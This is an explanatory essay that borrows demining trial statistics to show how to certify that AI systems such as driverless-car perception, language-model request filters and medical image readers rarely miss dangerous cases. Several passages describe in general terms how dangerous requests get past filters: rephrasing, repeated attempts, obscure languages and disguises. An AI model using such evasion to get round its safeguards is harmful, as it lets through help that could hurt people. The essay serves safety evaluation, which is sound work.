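# Using demining test methods to certify that autonomous systems rarely miss

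## What a demining trial measures and what a certificate of reliability claims

Humanitarian demining means finding and removing landmines and other explosives left after a war, so that civilians can use the land again. Before a demining organisation relies on a metal detector, a dog or a machine, testers can bury targets at recorded positions, have the ground searched, and count how many the search finds. The aim of such a trial is to show that the method misses almost nothing. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar task when a system must notice something rare and dangerous, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

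Measuring how often a demining method misses mines is hard because targets are few. The United Nations once promoted a standard of 99.6% clearance. Gasser and Thomas (2000), in *The Problem of Evaluating the Performance of Landmine Detection Systems*, calculated that if a team finds five mines in a field and knows of none that it missed, the result gives less than 2% confidence that its method reaches that level. A method that misses a tenth of all mines will still find five out of five in 59% of cases. If the team did leave a sixth mine in the ground, it found only 83% of the mines, and its records would not show the miss.

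In a trial, testers can count the misses because they placed the targets themselves, whereas nobody knows how many mines a real minefield held at the start. But trials are less realistic. To bury surrogates (safe stand-ins for mines), testers have to disturb the soil and vegetation that make real mines hard to find, and deminers may work differently on ground they know is safe.

### How deminers search land

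Armies have cleared mines for more than 80 years, usually to open a single route quickly, and a commander may accept losses on the way. *Metal detector handbook for humanitarian demining* (Guelle, Smith and colleagues, 2003) dates specialised civilian clearance to the late 1980s, when organisations began work in Afghanistan and Cambodia. Civilian deminers have to remove or destroy every explosive item down to a recorded depth. No casualties are acceptable among the deminers or the people who later farm or build on the land, so missing a mine is a far more serious failure than working slowly.

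Manual deminers usually use a metal detector, which produces a changing magnetic field and signals when nearby metal disturbs it. The deminer then probes or digs until they find the source, which is nearly always scrap. Some mines contain very little metal, and some soils and stones are magnetic enough to set off the detector. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and picks up echoes from objects whose electrical properties differ from those of the soil. It can help a deminer tell a plastic mine case from a nail, and some hand-held detectors combine it with a metal detector. Dogs and rats sniff for traces of explosive. Machines beat the ground with flails, turn it with tillers or sift it.

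Several of these methods do not count as clearance on their own. In *A Review of External Post-Clearance Inspection in Mine Action* (2012), the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), a foundation that advises mine action programmes, lists the methods that do. They include manual clearance, two accredited dogs, a machine followed by a second method, and full excavation to a specified depth. Because one dog is not enough, a trial of a single dog measures only one component of the procedure. The miss rate of the pair also depends on whether both dogs tend to overlook the same mines.

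Trials of hand-held detectors also measure more than the instrument. Mueller, Gaal and colleagues (2004), in *ITEP Test Trials for Detection Reliability Assessment of Metal Detectors*, count the environment and the human operator among the factors that make up detection reliability. Testers can measure some of these factors one at a time in a laboratory, but they need a statistical trial to measure the operator's effect. For example, Gasser and Thomas note that many detectors indicate a target by a change of pitch, and people differ more than tenfold in how small a change they can hear. The "system" on a certificate therefore has to mean the instrument, the procedure and the person together.

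### Who sets the rules and who checks them

Deminers work under the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), for which the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) is responsible. The United Nations first issued the standards in 1997 under another name and has since widened them to cover risk education, stockpile destruction and other work. A Review Board oversees revisions, and GICHD's *A Guide to International Mine Action Standards* (2009) lists its members as UN agencies, donors, demining companies and charities, research institutions and national authorities. The standards cover people as well as equipment. Hartley, Pechera and Logie's *IMAS* describes a test and evaluation protocol that sets out 115 competencies for the handlers and instructors of detection animals.

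IMAS is a framework whose force depends on how each country applies it. A national mine action authority writes national standards, which may depart from IMAS to suit local conditions. A mine action centre usually acts as the authority's operational office. Operators (charities, companies or military units) do the clearing under their own written procedures. Test centres supply measurements. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, contributed to a 2003 agreement among experts on how to test metal detectors.

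Operators routinely describe themselves as "IMAS compliant". Hewitson, of the company Fenix Insight, objects that it is unclear what the phrase means, how anyone could know it is true, and who has the authority to say it. The standards also mix requirements ("shall") with preferences ("should") and possibilities ("may"), so someone who reads a certificate needs to know which of these the holder has met.

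Authorities check operators in two ways. Quality assurance examines the process, to give confidence that the work will meet its requirements. Quality control examines the finished product, which in demining is the cleared land. UNMAS's *Quality Management in Mine Action* (2016) summarizes quality control with the question "did we get what we wanted?" *Quality Assurance and Quality Control Process* (2020), from Afghanistan's mine action authority, DMAC, defines quality assurance as accreditation and monitoring, and quality control as inspection.

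Accreditation is formal permission, given before work starts, for an organisation, an animal team or a tool to do stated work. Under SLNMAC's *The Accreditation Process* (2010), an organisation in Sri Lanka has to pass two levels before it may start, one for the organisation and one for its operations. Lebanon's mine action centre authorises work only after it has appraised and accepted the operator's written procedures, according to LMAC's *Guide for the Accreditation of Mine Action Implementing Agencies* (2023).

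Monitoring takes place during the work. DMAC's procedure requires a visit to each project within a month of its start, and at least two visits a quarter. Post-clearance inspection takes place after the operator has finished, when an outside body searches a sample of the cleared land again before the owner receives it. GICHD found some confusion over the terms for these stages in all six countries its researchers visited, and in most cases people treated quality control as part of quality assurance.

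A trial before accreditation counts hits and misses on known targets. Monitoring can show that deminers still work as they did in the trial. Inspectors look for mines that the deminers left behind, but good clearance leaves very few. Trevelyan (2000) calculated in *Quality Standards for Demining* that inspectors would therefore have to search almost the entire minefield again to be confident. Much of the evidence must therefore come from the trial.

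DMAC also separates objective confidence, a mathematical probability that clearance has reached the required level, from subjective confidence, which rests on perception and judgement. After each visit the monitor rates subjective confidence as high, medium or low, and that rating may determine how much land inspectors sample. An experienced monitor's impression is useful for deciding where to look harder, but it cannot support a numerical miss rate.

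"Accreditation" means different things in demining and in the ISO 9000 family of quality standards. In demining, the operator receives accreditation. UNMAS's *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2003) notes that under ISO 9000, an accreditation body approves the certifiers, who then award certificates to organisations.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A target is an item the system is supposed to find. Each place or case the system examines has four possible outcomes.

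| | System reports a target | System reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No target present** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A miss is a target that was within the stated requirement but that the system did not report. If the contract asks for clearance to a depth of 10 centimetres, an unreported mine at 30 centimetres is dangerous but does not count as a miss. The hit ratio is the share of targets that the system found in one trial, such as 47 out of 50, or 94%. The probability of detection is the chance that the system finds a target of a stated kind under stated conditions. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from the hit ratio, which varies between trials. A second trial of the same system might well find 45 or 49 of the 50 targets. The miss rate is one minus the probability of detection.

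Testers measure false alarms differently, as a number per unit of area, because a field has no natural number of "places without a mine". For an AI system that handles separate images or messages, they can divide the number of false alarms by the number of cases.

What counts as a false alarm also depends on the purpose of the search. A soldier crossing a minefield under fire regards a signal from a piece of rusty scrap as false. Guelle and colleagues explain that civilian deminers generally do not, because the later check often requires ground free of all metal. Gasser and Thomas propose calling a signal from scrap an "unwanted alarm", since the detector was right to pick it up, and keeping "false alarm" for signals from mineral soil or interference. This distinction is useful for improving a detector. For certification, it is simpler to state what the targets are and count every report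 with no target behind it as a false alarm.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is a poor guide when targets are rare. Gasser and Thomas give figures for a site in Cambodia of 19,489 square metres, where deminers found 5 mines, 7 items of unexploded ordnance and 20,015 fragments of metal. A device that called every one of these objects harmless would be right about all the fragments and wrong about the 12 explosives, so its accuracy would be 99.94% and its miss rate 100%. A second device that found 11 of the 12 explosives but raised false alarms on 2,000 fragments would have an accuracy of only 90%, but its miss rate would be about 8%, so it would be the better choice for demining.

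That site was not unusual. Most of the land that survey teams select for clearance turns out to contain no explosives. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 programmes in which only 2% of 292 square kilometres of physically cleared land had contained mines or other explosive remnants.

Misses also trade off against false alarms. Deminers who believe an area holds no minimum-metal mines sometimes turn down the detector's sensitivity so that they dig fewer holes, but this lowers the probability of detection. Guelle and colleagues warn that anyone who later checks that ground with a detector has to use the same model at the same setting. Most AI detectors have an equivalent control, a threshold on a score, and whoever sets it chooses how many misses to accept for fewer false alarms. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and the setting.

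### Four AI systems and the parts of a certificate

Four AI systems will serve as examples.

A driverless car's perception software uses data from cameras and other sensors to list the objects around the car. Its targets include pedestrians, and it misses one when a pedestrian within the required range is not on the list.

A request filter screens what people type into a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its targets are dangerous requests, such as those for help making a weapon. The filter misses when it lets a dangerous request through, and it raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless one, such as a student's question about chemistry homework.

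An AI system that reads medical images marks suspected disease, such as a tumour on a breast X-ray. A miss may delay treatment, while a false alarm sends a healthy person for more tests.

The last example, software that looks for mines in drone photographs, comes from demining itself. An ordinary camera cannot see through soil, so the testers have to decide whether a fully buried mine counts as a target.

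Before people depend on such a system, evaluators collect cases for which they know the right answer, run the system on them and compare its output with the answers. This pre-deployment evaluation corresponds to the trial before accreditation. Checks on the system in use correspond to monitoring, and a second review of a sample of its finished work corresponds to post-clearance inspection. The demining standards and trials described above do not establish that this analogy holds. One clear difference is that a buried mine does not respond to the detector, whereas a person who wants dangerous help can rephrase a request until the filter lets it pass.

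A certificate of reliability specifies a system, its targets, the conditions of use, an upper bound on the miss rate and a confidence level. An invented certificate for a metal detector might state that Model X, at sensitivity setting 4 and used by deminers trained in procedure Y, misses at most 5% of type Z mines at depths down to 10 centimetres in dry sandy soil, with 95% confidence. The 5% is the confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the trial result. The 95% means that if the true miss rate were higher than 5%, a trial would produce a result this good at most one time in twenty. The claim does not cover a change to the system, targets or conditions, such as a software update or wet clay.

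Such a certificate covers a method, not a piece of land. Mine action has a separate document for land, the handover certificate, which records that suspicion of an explosive hazard has gone or has fallen to a tolerable level. The number of mines left in the ground depends on how many there were as well as on the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, deminers would on average leave 50 mines in a field that held 1,000, and usually none in a field that held six. Likewise, a request filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests lets through about one when a hundred arrive in a month, and about a thousand when a hundred thousand arrive.

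## Setting the tolerable miss rate and defining a miss

Before a trial starts, someone has to choose the highest miss rate they will accept. That figure determines how many targets the testers need and whether the system passes. The mine action field once used a fixed percentage but later dropped it.

### The 99.6% standard

The UN issued the first international standards for humanitarian demining in March 1997, after working groups proposed them at a conference in Denmark in July 1996 (UNMAS, *Land Release*, 2009, foreword). The standards set satisfactory clearance at 99.6% of the munitions in the ground. Within months, Lauritzen and Larsen objected in *Quality Assurance for Civilian Mine and Munitions Clearance* (1997) that deminers had no way to prove they had reached this level.

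The figure's origin is unclear. Lauritzen and Larsen attribute it to the UN but give no derivation. Trevelyan, writing while the UN was redrafting the standards, found little basis in the literature for a replacement.

Deminers cannot verify the percentage of mines cleared at a site, because nobody knows how many it held. A second search by the same method does not verify it either, because whatever caused the first team to miss a mine may cause the second team to miss it too.

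At most sites the standard also in effect requires finding every mine, because a field with one missed mine meets 99.6% only if it held at least 250 mines. The figure makes more sense as a method's probability of detection, which testers can estimate with targets they have placed. Showing 99.6% with 95% confidence would take about 750 targets found without a miss.

Critics also disputed the 99.6% level. Lauritzen and Larsen thought that leaving four mines out of every thousand was too many for a school or kindergarten, whereas the owner of a meadow might accept a lower standard. *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, from Norwegian defence researchers, argues that 99.6% is too low if mines are not to remain the leading cause of death in a cleared region. It proposes searching the same ground with several different tools, each of which finds 80–90% of the mines. If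 the tools miss mines independently of one another, two that each miss 10% will together miss 1%, and three will miss 0.1%, while the costs only add up. Independence is hard to guarantee, because some mines, such as deep ones, are difficult for both a metal detector and a dog to find.

### Everything in a specified area, to a specified depth

The UN reissued its standards as IMAS in October 2001, and IMAS defines clearance without a percentage. The older wording, given in GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* (on improvised explosive devices), required deminers to remove or destroy all mines and explosive remnants "from a specified area to a specified depth". The national authority, or a body acting for it, sets the depth.

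Depth is a poor measure inside a building, where a fighter may have hidden a device in a cupboard or behind a wall. The 2018 definition therefore adds "or other agreed parameters", which the national authority or the body that assigns the task can set. A building counts as cleared when all its structural surfaces, loose items and household fittings are free of explosives. The UNMAS advisory note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) recommends that national standards set a minimum target size as well as a minimum depth.

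This kind of requirement is easier to enforce than a percentage. If a farmer later finds a mine within the specified area and depth, the clearance failed the requirement. Under the 99.6% standard, the operator could have replied that the mine belonged to the permitted 0.4%.

However, a tester cannot use "all" as a pass mark, because no trial can show that a miss rate is zero. An authority also needs a tolerable miss rate to decide whether a method that misses 3% is good enough, or whether a second search is worth its cost.

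In practice, deminers can fall well short of finding all the mines. GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas* (2005) describes a trial in which experienced deminers with metal detectors found only 90% of the mines, although the soil was neutral and free of scrap and the targets were easy to detect. They did not dig where their detectors signalled. The full procedure, which includes digging, appeared to find more, because digging makes deminers cover the ground in more detail.

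### All reasonable effort

IMAS uses the idea of "all reasonable effort" to deal with the gap between "all" and what deminers can achieve. UNMAS defines this as the minimum acceptable level of effort to find and record contaminated areas or to remove explosives from them. Operators have reached it when committing more resources would be unreasonable given the results they could expect. Each national authority has to define the criteria for its own country.

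The idea covers survey as well as clearance. Surveyors may release land after interviews and a study of records, or after a partial search with detectors, dogs or machines. In either case, UNMAS asks for the same confidence that the land is free of explosives as after full clearance. If nobody found evidence of explosives, the operator has to show that the work could reasonably have been expected to find it had explosives been there. If someone did find evidence, it must be reasonable to expect that the work found and removed everything within the specified limits.

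Both criteria depend on the probability of detection, because they concern whether a search would have found anything that was there. But UNMAS doesn't put a number on "reasonably". A team could follow every approved step with a detector that misses a tenth of the mines. A measured miss rate would reveal this problem, but the paperwork alone would not.

Judging effort has a clear advantage when someone must decide when to stop. GICHD's researchers visited a site in Cambodia, roughly 500 by 700 metres, where 35 deminers had cleared 40% of the ground in six months. The deminers had found 30 mines, all in one straight line, and local information suggested there were no others. The managers still planned nine more months of clearance. GICHD thought it more sensible to set the remaining land aside and use the deminers elsewhere.

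Effort also determines who is liable. According to UNMAS, an operator who followed the agreed policy is in principle not liable for a mine found later. An operator who was grossly negligent or lacked accreditation is liable if the missed mine causes an accident. This protects honest operators from blame for bad luck, but people who use the land learn little from it about their risk. UNMAS calls the risk that remains after all reasonable effort "residual risk" and proposes measuring it over time by recording accidents and missed items on released land.

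An AI developer could likewise document a careful evaluation process and still have a filter that misses one dangerous request in ten. A certificate should therefore record the process and the miss rate separately.

### From consequences to a miss rate

The number of targets that a system can be expected to miss is:

expected misses = number of targets met × miss rate

The certifier sets the maximum miss rate by dividing the number of misses that people can tolerate by the number of targets the system will meet.

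Some deminers reject any tolerable number of missed mines. According to the GICHD book *Mine Action*, there can be no missed mines in humanitarian work, and any later accident would destroy local people's confidence in using the land. That is a good reason to aim for zero and to count lost confidence among the consequences of a miss, but it does not help a tester choose between two imperfect methods. A limit on the miss rate also need not stop anyone from removing every mine they can find.

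Trevelyan worked out a tolerable level for Afghanistan from records of cleared minefields. A proposal under discussion in 2000 would have accepted about three devices per 1,000 square metres after clearance. Most Afghan minefields had held fewer than that to begin with, so they would have met the proposed standard without being cleared.

Trevelyan's alternative began with two assumptions, that clearance removes 99% of devices and that the resulting land is acceptably safe. Removing 99% from a field with 0.01 devices per square metre leaves 0.0001, and a field with 0.001 ends up with 0.00001. Trevelyan concluded that the acceptable level lay between these two results, or between one device per hectare and one per ten hectares. (The article says at one point that nearly all the fields held more than 0.01 devices per square metre, but the rest of the argument only works if nearly all held less.)

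The tolerable miss rate then depends on how many mines a field held at the start:

| Mines per hectare before clearance | Tolerable miss rate if one mine per hectare may remain | Tolerable miss rate if one mine per ten hectares may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

The 100% in the first row means the field would need no clearance, which few farmers would accept. The assumptions are weak because Trevelyan inferred what is tolerable from what deminers were already thought to achieve, and the 99% was an estimate. If clearance had removed only 90% of devices, the same reasoning would have made ten times as many leftover mines acceptable.

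Trevelyan also acknowledged that the method leaves out how people use the land. A mine under a footpath is more dangerous than one in open grazing land, and more people use an area once it seems safe. In parts of Cambodia, families use mined land in the dry season, when the ground is hard, and avoid it in the wet season, when mines go off more easily.

A certifier can include such factors by starting from the harm that people will tolerate. Keeley, a mine action consultant writing in *Counter-IED Report* in 2026, borrows a rule of thumb from other industries that a yearly risk of one in a million is tolerable. Laos has just under 8 million people, so the rule would allow 8 casualties a year. Explosives killed or injured 47 people there in 2023, about six times as many. The rule would allow only 3 casualties a year if it were applied just to the seven provinces that had casualties.

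The choice of population matters because an average can hide a small group at high risk. GICHD notes that averaging over a whole country may be the wrong method if everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. For a certificate, the relevant population is the people who will use the land.

Suppose a field held 20 mines, 50 people will farm it, and each mine left behind has a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone in a given year. If the tolerable risk is one in a million per person per year, the 50 farmers together may suffer at most 0.00005 injuries a year. The expected number of injuries per year is 20 × miss rate × 1/50, so the miss rate must not exceed 0.0125%, or one mine in 8,000. The old UN standard allowed a miss rate of 0.4%, which would put each farmer's risk at 32 times the tolerable level.

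No trial of ordinary size could demonstrate a miss rate of 0.0125%. The certifier can instead require a second, different search, restrict how people use the land, or admit that the evidence supports only a weaker claim. The 0.0125% also depends on the 1 in 50 figure, which is a guess here. A real certifier would look for accident records from similar land and repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value.

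The same method works for a request filter. Suppose a filter screens 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous. It receives 100 dangerous requests a day, or 36,500 a year. At a miss rate of 0.4%, it would let through 146 a year. If the company can tolerate 10 a year, the miss rate must not exceed about 0.027%.

The company may be able to relax that limit if it has a second safeguard. If the language model refuses nine out of ten of the dangerous requests that get past the filter, the filter can miss up to 0.27%. But the company has to measure that refusal rate on requests that the filter missed. A request in an obscure language or a clever disguise might get past both safeguards, so the model's refusal rate on ordinary dangerous requests would overstate how many of these requests it refuses.

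The number of targets is also less certain than in a minefield. A miss rate measured on last year's requests does not predict how many dangerous requests will come next year. The tolerable miss rate depends on that number, so the certificate should state the number used to set it.

### How close a report must come to the target

In a field trial, the deminer marks where the detector gave a signal, but the mark is rarely exactly above the target. Testers therefore draw a circle around each target, called the detection halo, and count a mark inside it as a hit.

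The usual rule for deciding whether a mark counts as a detection comes from CEN's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), also known as CWA 14747, an expert agreement on testing metal detectors. The mark must fall within the target's halo, a circle whose radius is half the horizontal extent of the target's metal parts, plus 100 millimetres. For a mine whose metal parts span 60 millimetres, the radius is 130 millimetres. A mark 150 millimetres away counts as a false alarm, and the mine counts as missed if no other mark falls within the halo. The Estonian standards catalogue lists the CEN agreement as withdrawn since March 2016, so a certificate that relies on the halo should state the rule in full.

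The size of the halo can decide whether a detector passes. In a 2009 trial, hit ratios ranged from about 0.5 in laterite, an iron-rich tropical soil that interferes with metal detectors, to about 0.9 in humus. When the testers doubled the halo, most of the detectors exceeded 0.9.

One possible explanation is that the detectors responded to the mines but the operators placed their marks too far away. If so, better training or digging a wider area around each signal might solve the problem. Until then, the stricter score is the right one for safety, because a deminer who digs in the wrong place may leave the mine behind or strike it from above.

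The other explanation is chance. Doubling the radius quadruples the circle's area, so more false alarms fall inside it. If false alarms are scattered at random at an average of one per square metre, a circle with a radius of 130 millimetres has a 5% chance of containing at least one. At 260 millimetres, the chance is 19%. For chance alone to raise the hit ratio from 0.5 to 0.9, there would have to be about ten false alarms per square metre.

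Testers can measure how often chance produces a hit by drawing imaginary halos of the same size on ground where they buried nothing, then counting how many contain a mark. If 20% of these empty halos contain one, chance will also turn about 20% of the real misses into hits. Testers should fix the halo size before the trial, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can turn a failure into a pass.

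### Late, partial and repeated detections in AI systems

A driverless car must detect a pedestrian in time as well as in the right place. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres during a half-second delay before braking, then needs about 14 more to stop on a dry road. If the software first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car will still be moving at about 32 kilometres an hour when it reaches them. Counting that detection as a hit is misleading, so the definition of a miss should include a deadline, such as detection at least 21 metres away at that speed, with a longer distance for wet roads.

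A flag can be incomplete as well as late. A request filter might label a message "sensitive" without blocking it, or block the sixth message in a conversation after the model has answered the dangerous part in the fifth. Software that reads breast X-rays might mark the correct breast but the wrong spot, leading the radiologist to examine healthy tissue and dismiss the warning. In each case, the flag counts as a hit only if it was early enough and specific enough for the next person or system to prevent the harm.

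The certificate should count pedestrians rather than camera frames, and apply the deadline to each pedestrian. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames. Software that misses pedestrians in 10% of those frames might miss every pedestrian for a few scattered frames, which may be harmless, or it might miss one pedestrian in ten entirely. The average over frames is the same in both cases.

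Repeated attempts create the opposite problem for request filters. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous messages and someone tries ten versions of the same request, the chance that at least one gets through is nearly 10%, assuming the attempts are independent. People who learn from each refusal may succeed more often. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, the natural unit for counting misses is the person or the whole series of attempts.

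Developers may prefer to report misses per hour or per mile, but these figures depend on how many targets the system encounters as well as the fraction it misses. Suppose a car's software misses 0.1% of pedestrians. In a city with two pedestrians per mile, it will miss one every 500 miles on average. On a motorway with one pedestrian per thousand miles, it will miss one every million miles. A company could improve its figure per mile by driving on emptier roads. The rate per mile is useful for predicting harm on a particular route, but the certificate should also state the miss rate per pedestrian.

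### The price of fewer misses

Lowering the miss rate in demining leads to more false alarms, and each one takes time to dig up. According to *Mine Action*, early efforts to find mines with very little metal led manufacturers to build more sensitive detectors. Most can now find 0.1 grams of metal, but they are no better at distinguishing mines from scrap, so false alarms increased. At the Cambodian site that Gasser and Thomas described, deminers dug up about 1,700 metal fragments for every explosive item.

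Deminers who turn down the sensitivity of their detectors can work faster but can miss more mines. GICHD's *History, Summary and Conclusions of a Study of Manual Mine Clearance* reports that several groups searched to a shallower depth and left the sources of small metal signals in the ground, mainly to work faster. This may be reasonable where every likely mine is shallow and contains plenty of metal. Elsewhere, it raises the procedure's miss rate, even though the certificate still names the same detector. None of the groups that GICHD observed followed its own written procedures completely.

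False alarms can also cause misses. GICHD lists complacency after many false alarms among the reasons for demining accidents. A deminer who has dug up hundreds of nails may investigate the next signal less carefully. A trial on clean ground would not reveal this, because the operator gets few false alarms there.

Suppose one setting of the request filter above misses 1% of dangerous requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, while a stricter setting misses 0.1% and blocks 2%. With 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, the stricter setting would reduce the expected misses from one a day to one every ten days, but raise the number of blocked harmless requests from about 10,000 to about 200,000 a day. The company would block roughly 210,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stopped.

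Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do. It may be justified if a missed request could help someone kill thousands of people, but probably not if the worst likely outcome is a minor theft. The company might also send flagged requests to a second, slower check, as a deminer investigates a signal before treating it as a mine. However, the second check can also miss harmful requests.

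The certifier should set a tolerable miss rate and a limit on false alarms before the trial, and require the system to meet both at the same setting. Otherwise, a filter that blocks every request would pass because it would have no misses.

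## Calculating how many trials the claim needs

Once the certifier has chosen a tolerable miss rate, the testers can calculate how many targets the system has to find. If it finds every one, 59 targets are enough to support a probability of detection (POD) of 95% with 95% confidence. The old UN figure of 99.6% requires 748 targets at the same confidence.

### The zero-miss rule

The calculation assumes that the system has the same probability p of finding each target and that the results are independent, so a miss on one target does not make a miss on another more likely. The chance of finding two targets out of two is then p × p, and the chance of finding n out of n is pⁿ.

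A detector with a POD of 95% finds 59 targets out of 59 in slightly under 5% of trials, and a worse detector would do so even less often. Testers who see 59 hits and no misses can therefore claim a POD of at least 95% with 95% confidence. In general, n hits without a miss support a POD of p at confidence C when

pⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

For 95% at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.95) is −0.0513. Dividing gives 58.4, which the testers round up to 59.

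| POD to support | Highest miss rate | Targets needed at 95% confidence, no misses | Targets needed at 99% confidence, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.6% | 0.4% | 748 | 1,149 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate compatible with a trial with no misses is roughly 3 divided by the number of targets. The farmland example above, with its limit of 0.0125%, would need about 24,000 targets. Showing that the miss rate is below a limit one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many targets, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

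### The exact bound when the system misses some targets

A trial with misses can still support a claim, but a weaker one. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. If the system missed x targets out of n, the bound u is the miss rate at which a result of x misses or fewer would have a probability of exactly 1 − C:

Σ (n choose i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C, adding the terms from i = 0 to i = x

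Each term is the chance of exactly i misses. With x = 0, only the term (1 − u)ⁿ remains, and the formula reduces to the zero-miss rule. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(C, x + 1, n − x) solves the formula for u.

Suppose a detector finds 47 of 50 targets. The hit ratio is 94%, but the upper bound on the miss rate is 14.8%, so the trial supports a POD of only about 85%.

That bound is one-sided: it limits the miss rate only from above. Statistical software often gives a two-sided 95% interval instead. For 3 misses in 50 trials, that interval is 1.3% to 16.5%. It leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is really a 97.5% bound. With two-sided intervals, a tester would need to detect 72 targets without a miss, instead of 59, to support a POD of 95%. A certificate should use the one-sided bound and label it as one-sided, because it isn't a problem if the detector is better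 than certified.

### Gasser and Thomas's crate of mines

Gasser and Thomas use a crate of 1,000 mines to explain the problem. Some anti-tank mines from the former Yugoslavia came with a steel disc that the user could fit to make them easy to find later. In the crate, 996 mines have the disc and four do not, and the detector finds every mine with a disc and none without. If someone tests the detector on 20 mines taken at random, there is about a 92% chance that all 20 will have discs. The detector will therefore probably score 20 out of 20, even though it can never find four of the mines in the crate.

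To avoid quoting two percentages for each trial, they set the confidence equal to the POD. By this measure, a trial with no misses needs 22 targets for 90%, 59 for 95%, 459 for 99% and 1,378 for 99.6%. The last figure is higher than 748 only because it demands 99.6% confidence instead of 95%. Their convention makes it harder to mislead people, because a perfect score on 22 mines also supports a POD of 99.6% if the tester is content with 8% confidence. (Their figures for trials with two misses are too high. For 99% they list 913 targets, but the exact binomial calculation gives 838.)

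Gasser and Thomas call a trial of 1,378 targets "completely unrealistic". They expect that no feasible field trial could demonstrate a miss rate within a factor of ten of the one deminers want. They add that makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do not establish safety by waiting for failures and counting them. They propose recording the margin of detection instead, which is how far each signal lay above the level below which the detector would have missed the target.

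The 99.6% figure is right, but the 59 targets needed to certify 95% are far easier to bury than the 1,378 needed to certify 99.6%. A 95% certificate may be enough if a second, different search follows.

### The risk of failing a good system

A zero-miss test protects people against bad detectors, but it also rejects many good ones. A detector with a true POD of 99.8% misses half as many mines as the 99.6% standard allows. Its chance of finding all 748 mines is 0.998⁷⁴⁸, or about 22%, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 0.014%, about 1/28 of what the standard allows.

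Gasser and Thomas name this danger, the "producer's risk", but do not calculate it for the trial sizes in their table. It matters to deminers as well as manufacturers, because deminers may have to work with a worse detector if an authority rejects a good one.

Testers can reduce the risk by using more targets and allowing some misses. Each row below gives a test that supports a POD of 95% with 95% confidence.

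| Targets | Misses allowed | Chance that a system with a true POD of 98% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |

A system whose POD is exactly 95% has about a one in twenty chance of passing any of the five tests. For the 99.6% standard, testers would need about 4,860 targets, with up to 12 misses allowed, to give the 99.8% detector an 82% chance of passing. They should estimate how good the system is before the trial, then choose the number of targets and the number of allowed misses together. If the system is barely better than the standard, no trial of reasonable size will distinguish it from one that is slightly worse.

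### Twenty boxes for a detection dog

People who certify detection dogs sometimes divide the number of misses they will allow by the number of targets and treat the result as the dog's miss rate. Dunham recommends this method in *Statistics for working dogs*. In Dunham's example, the limit on misses is 5% and the dog may miss once. Since 1 divided by 20 is 5%, Dunham concludes that the test needs 20 boxes containing the target substance.

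But 5% is only the miss ratio in that one test. With one miss in 20, the 95% upper bound on the dog's miss rate is about 22%. Even finding all 20 targets would show only that the POD is at least about 86%. A dog that misses 10% of targets, twice the limit, will pass Dunham's test 39% of the time. To support a 5% miss rate while allowing one miss, the testers would need 93 boxes with targets. The same error affects Dunham's false alarm limit of two in 20 empty boxes, or 10%, since that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

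Dunham also describes a much harder test, in which a dog called Zara picked out the three targets among 96 containers on a wheel with no false alarms. There are 142,880 ways to choose three containers from 96, so the dog was almost certainly not guessing. Yet three hits out of three support a POD of only 37%. Showing a low miss rate takes many targets, however impressive each find is, even when there are enough wrong answers to rule out luck with very few.

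### Targets that share a cause of failure

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Gasser and Thomas concede that particular soil conditions might make a detector miss some mines and not others, but consider the consequences negligible. That is hard to accept, because every mine in a patch of magnetic soil is harder to detect.

Results can also be linked because they share an operator or a detector set-up. Gaal (2007), in *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance*, analysed metal-detector trials in Germany and Croatia. Measurements in Croatia in 2005 recorded the greatest height above a target at which each detector still gave a signal. That height varied widely, partly because of differences between operators and partly because of how they had set up the detector. If one person sets up one detector badly and then searches for 59 targets, the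 mistake affects all 59 results. Gaal recommends that testers use several operators and repeat the set-up when they measure detectors in soil.

Statisticians describe such a link with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if a miss on one target reveals nothing about the others in its group, and 1 if the system always finds or misses the whole group together. When the groups are of equal size, the number of independent targets that would give the same precision is approximately

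effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of targets and m is the number in each group.

Automated tests of AI systems can have very large groups. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 templates for dangerous requests and has a program produce 50 versions of each by changing names and details, for a total of 1,000 test cases. If the correlation within a template is 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170. If a filter blocks all 1,000 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is therefore about 1.75%, compared with 0.3% if all the cases were independent.

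Adding more versions of each template hardly helps. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, even if the program produces a million requests. If the evaluator instead wrote 100 templates and used ten versions of each, the 1,000 cases would have an effective sample size of about 526.

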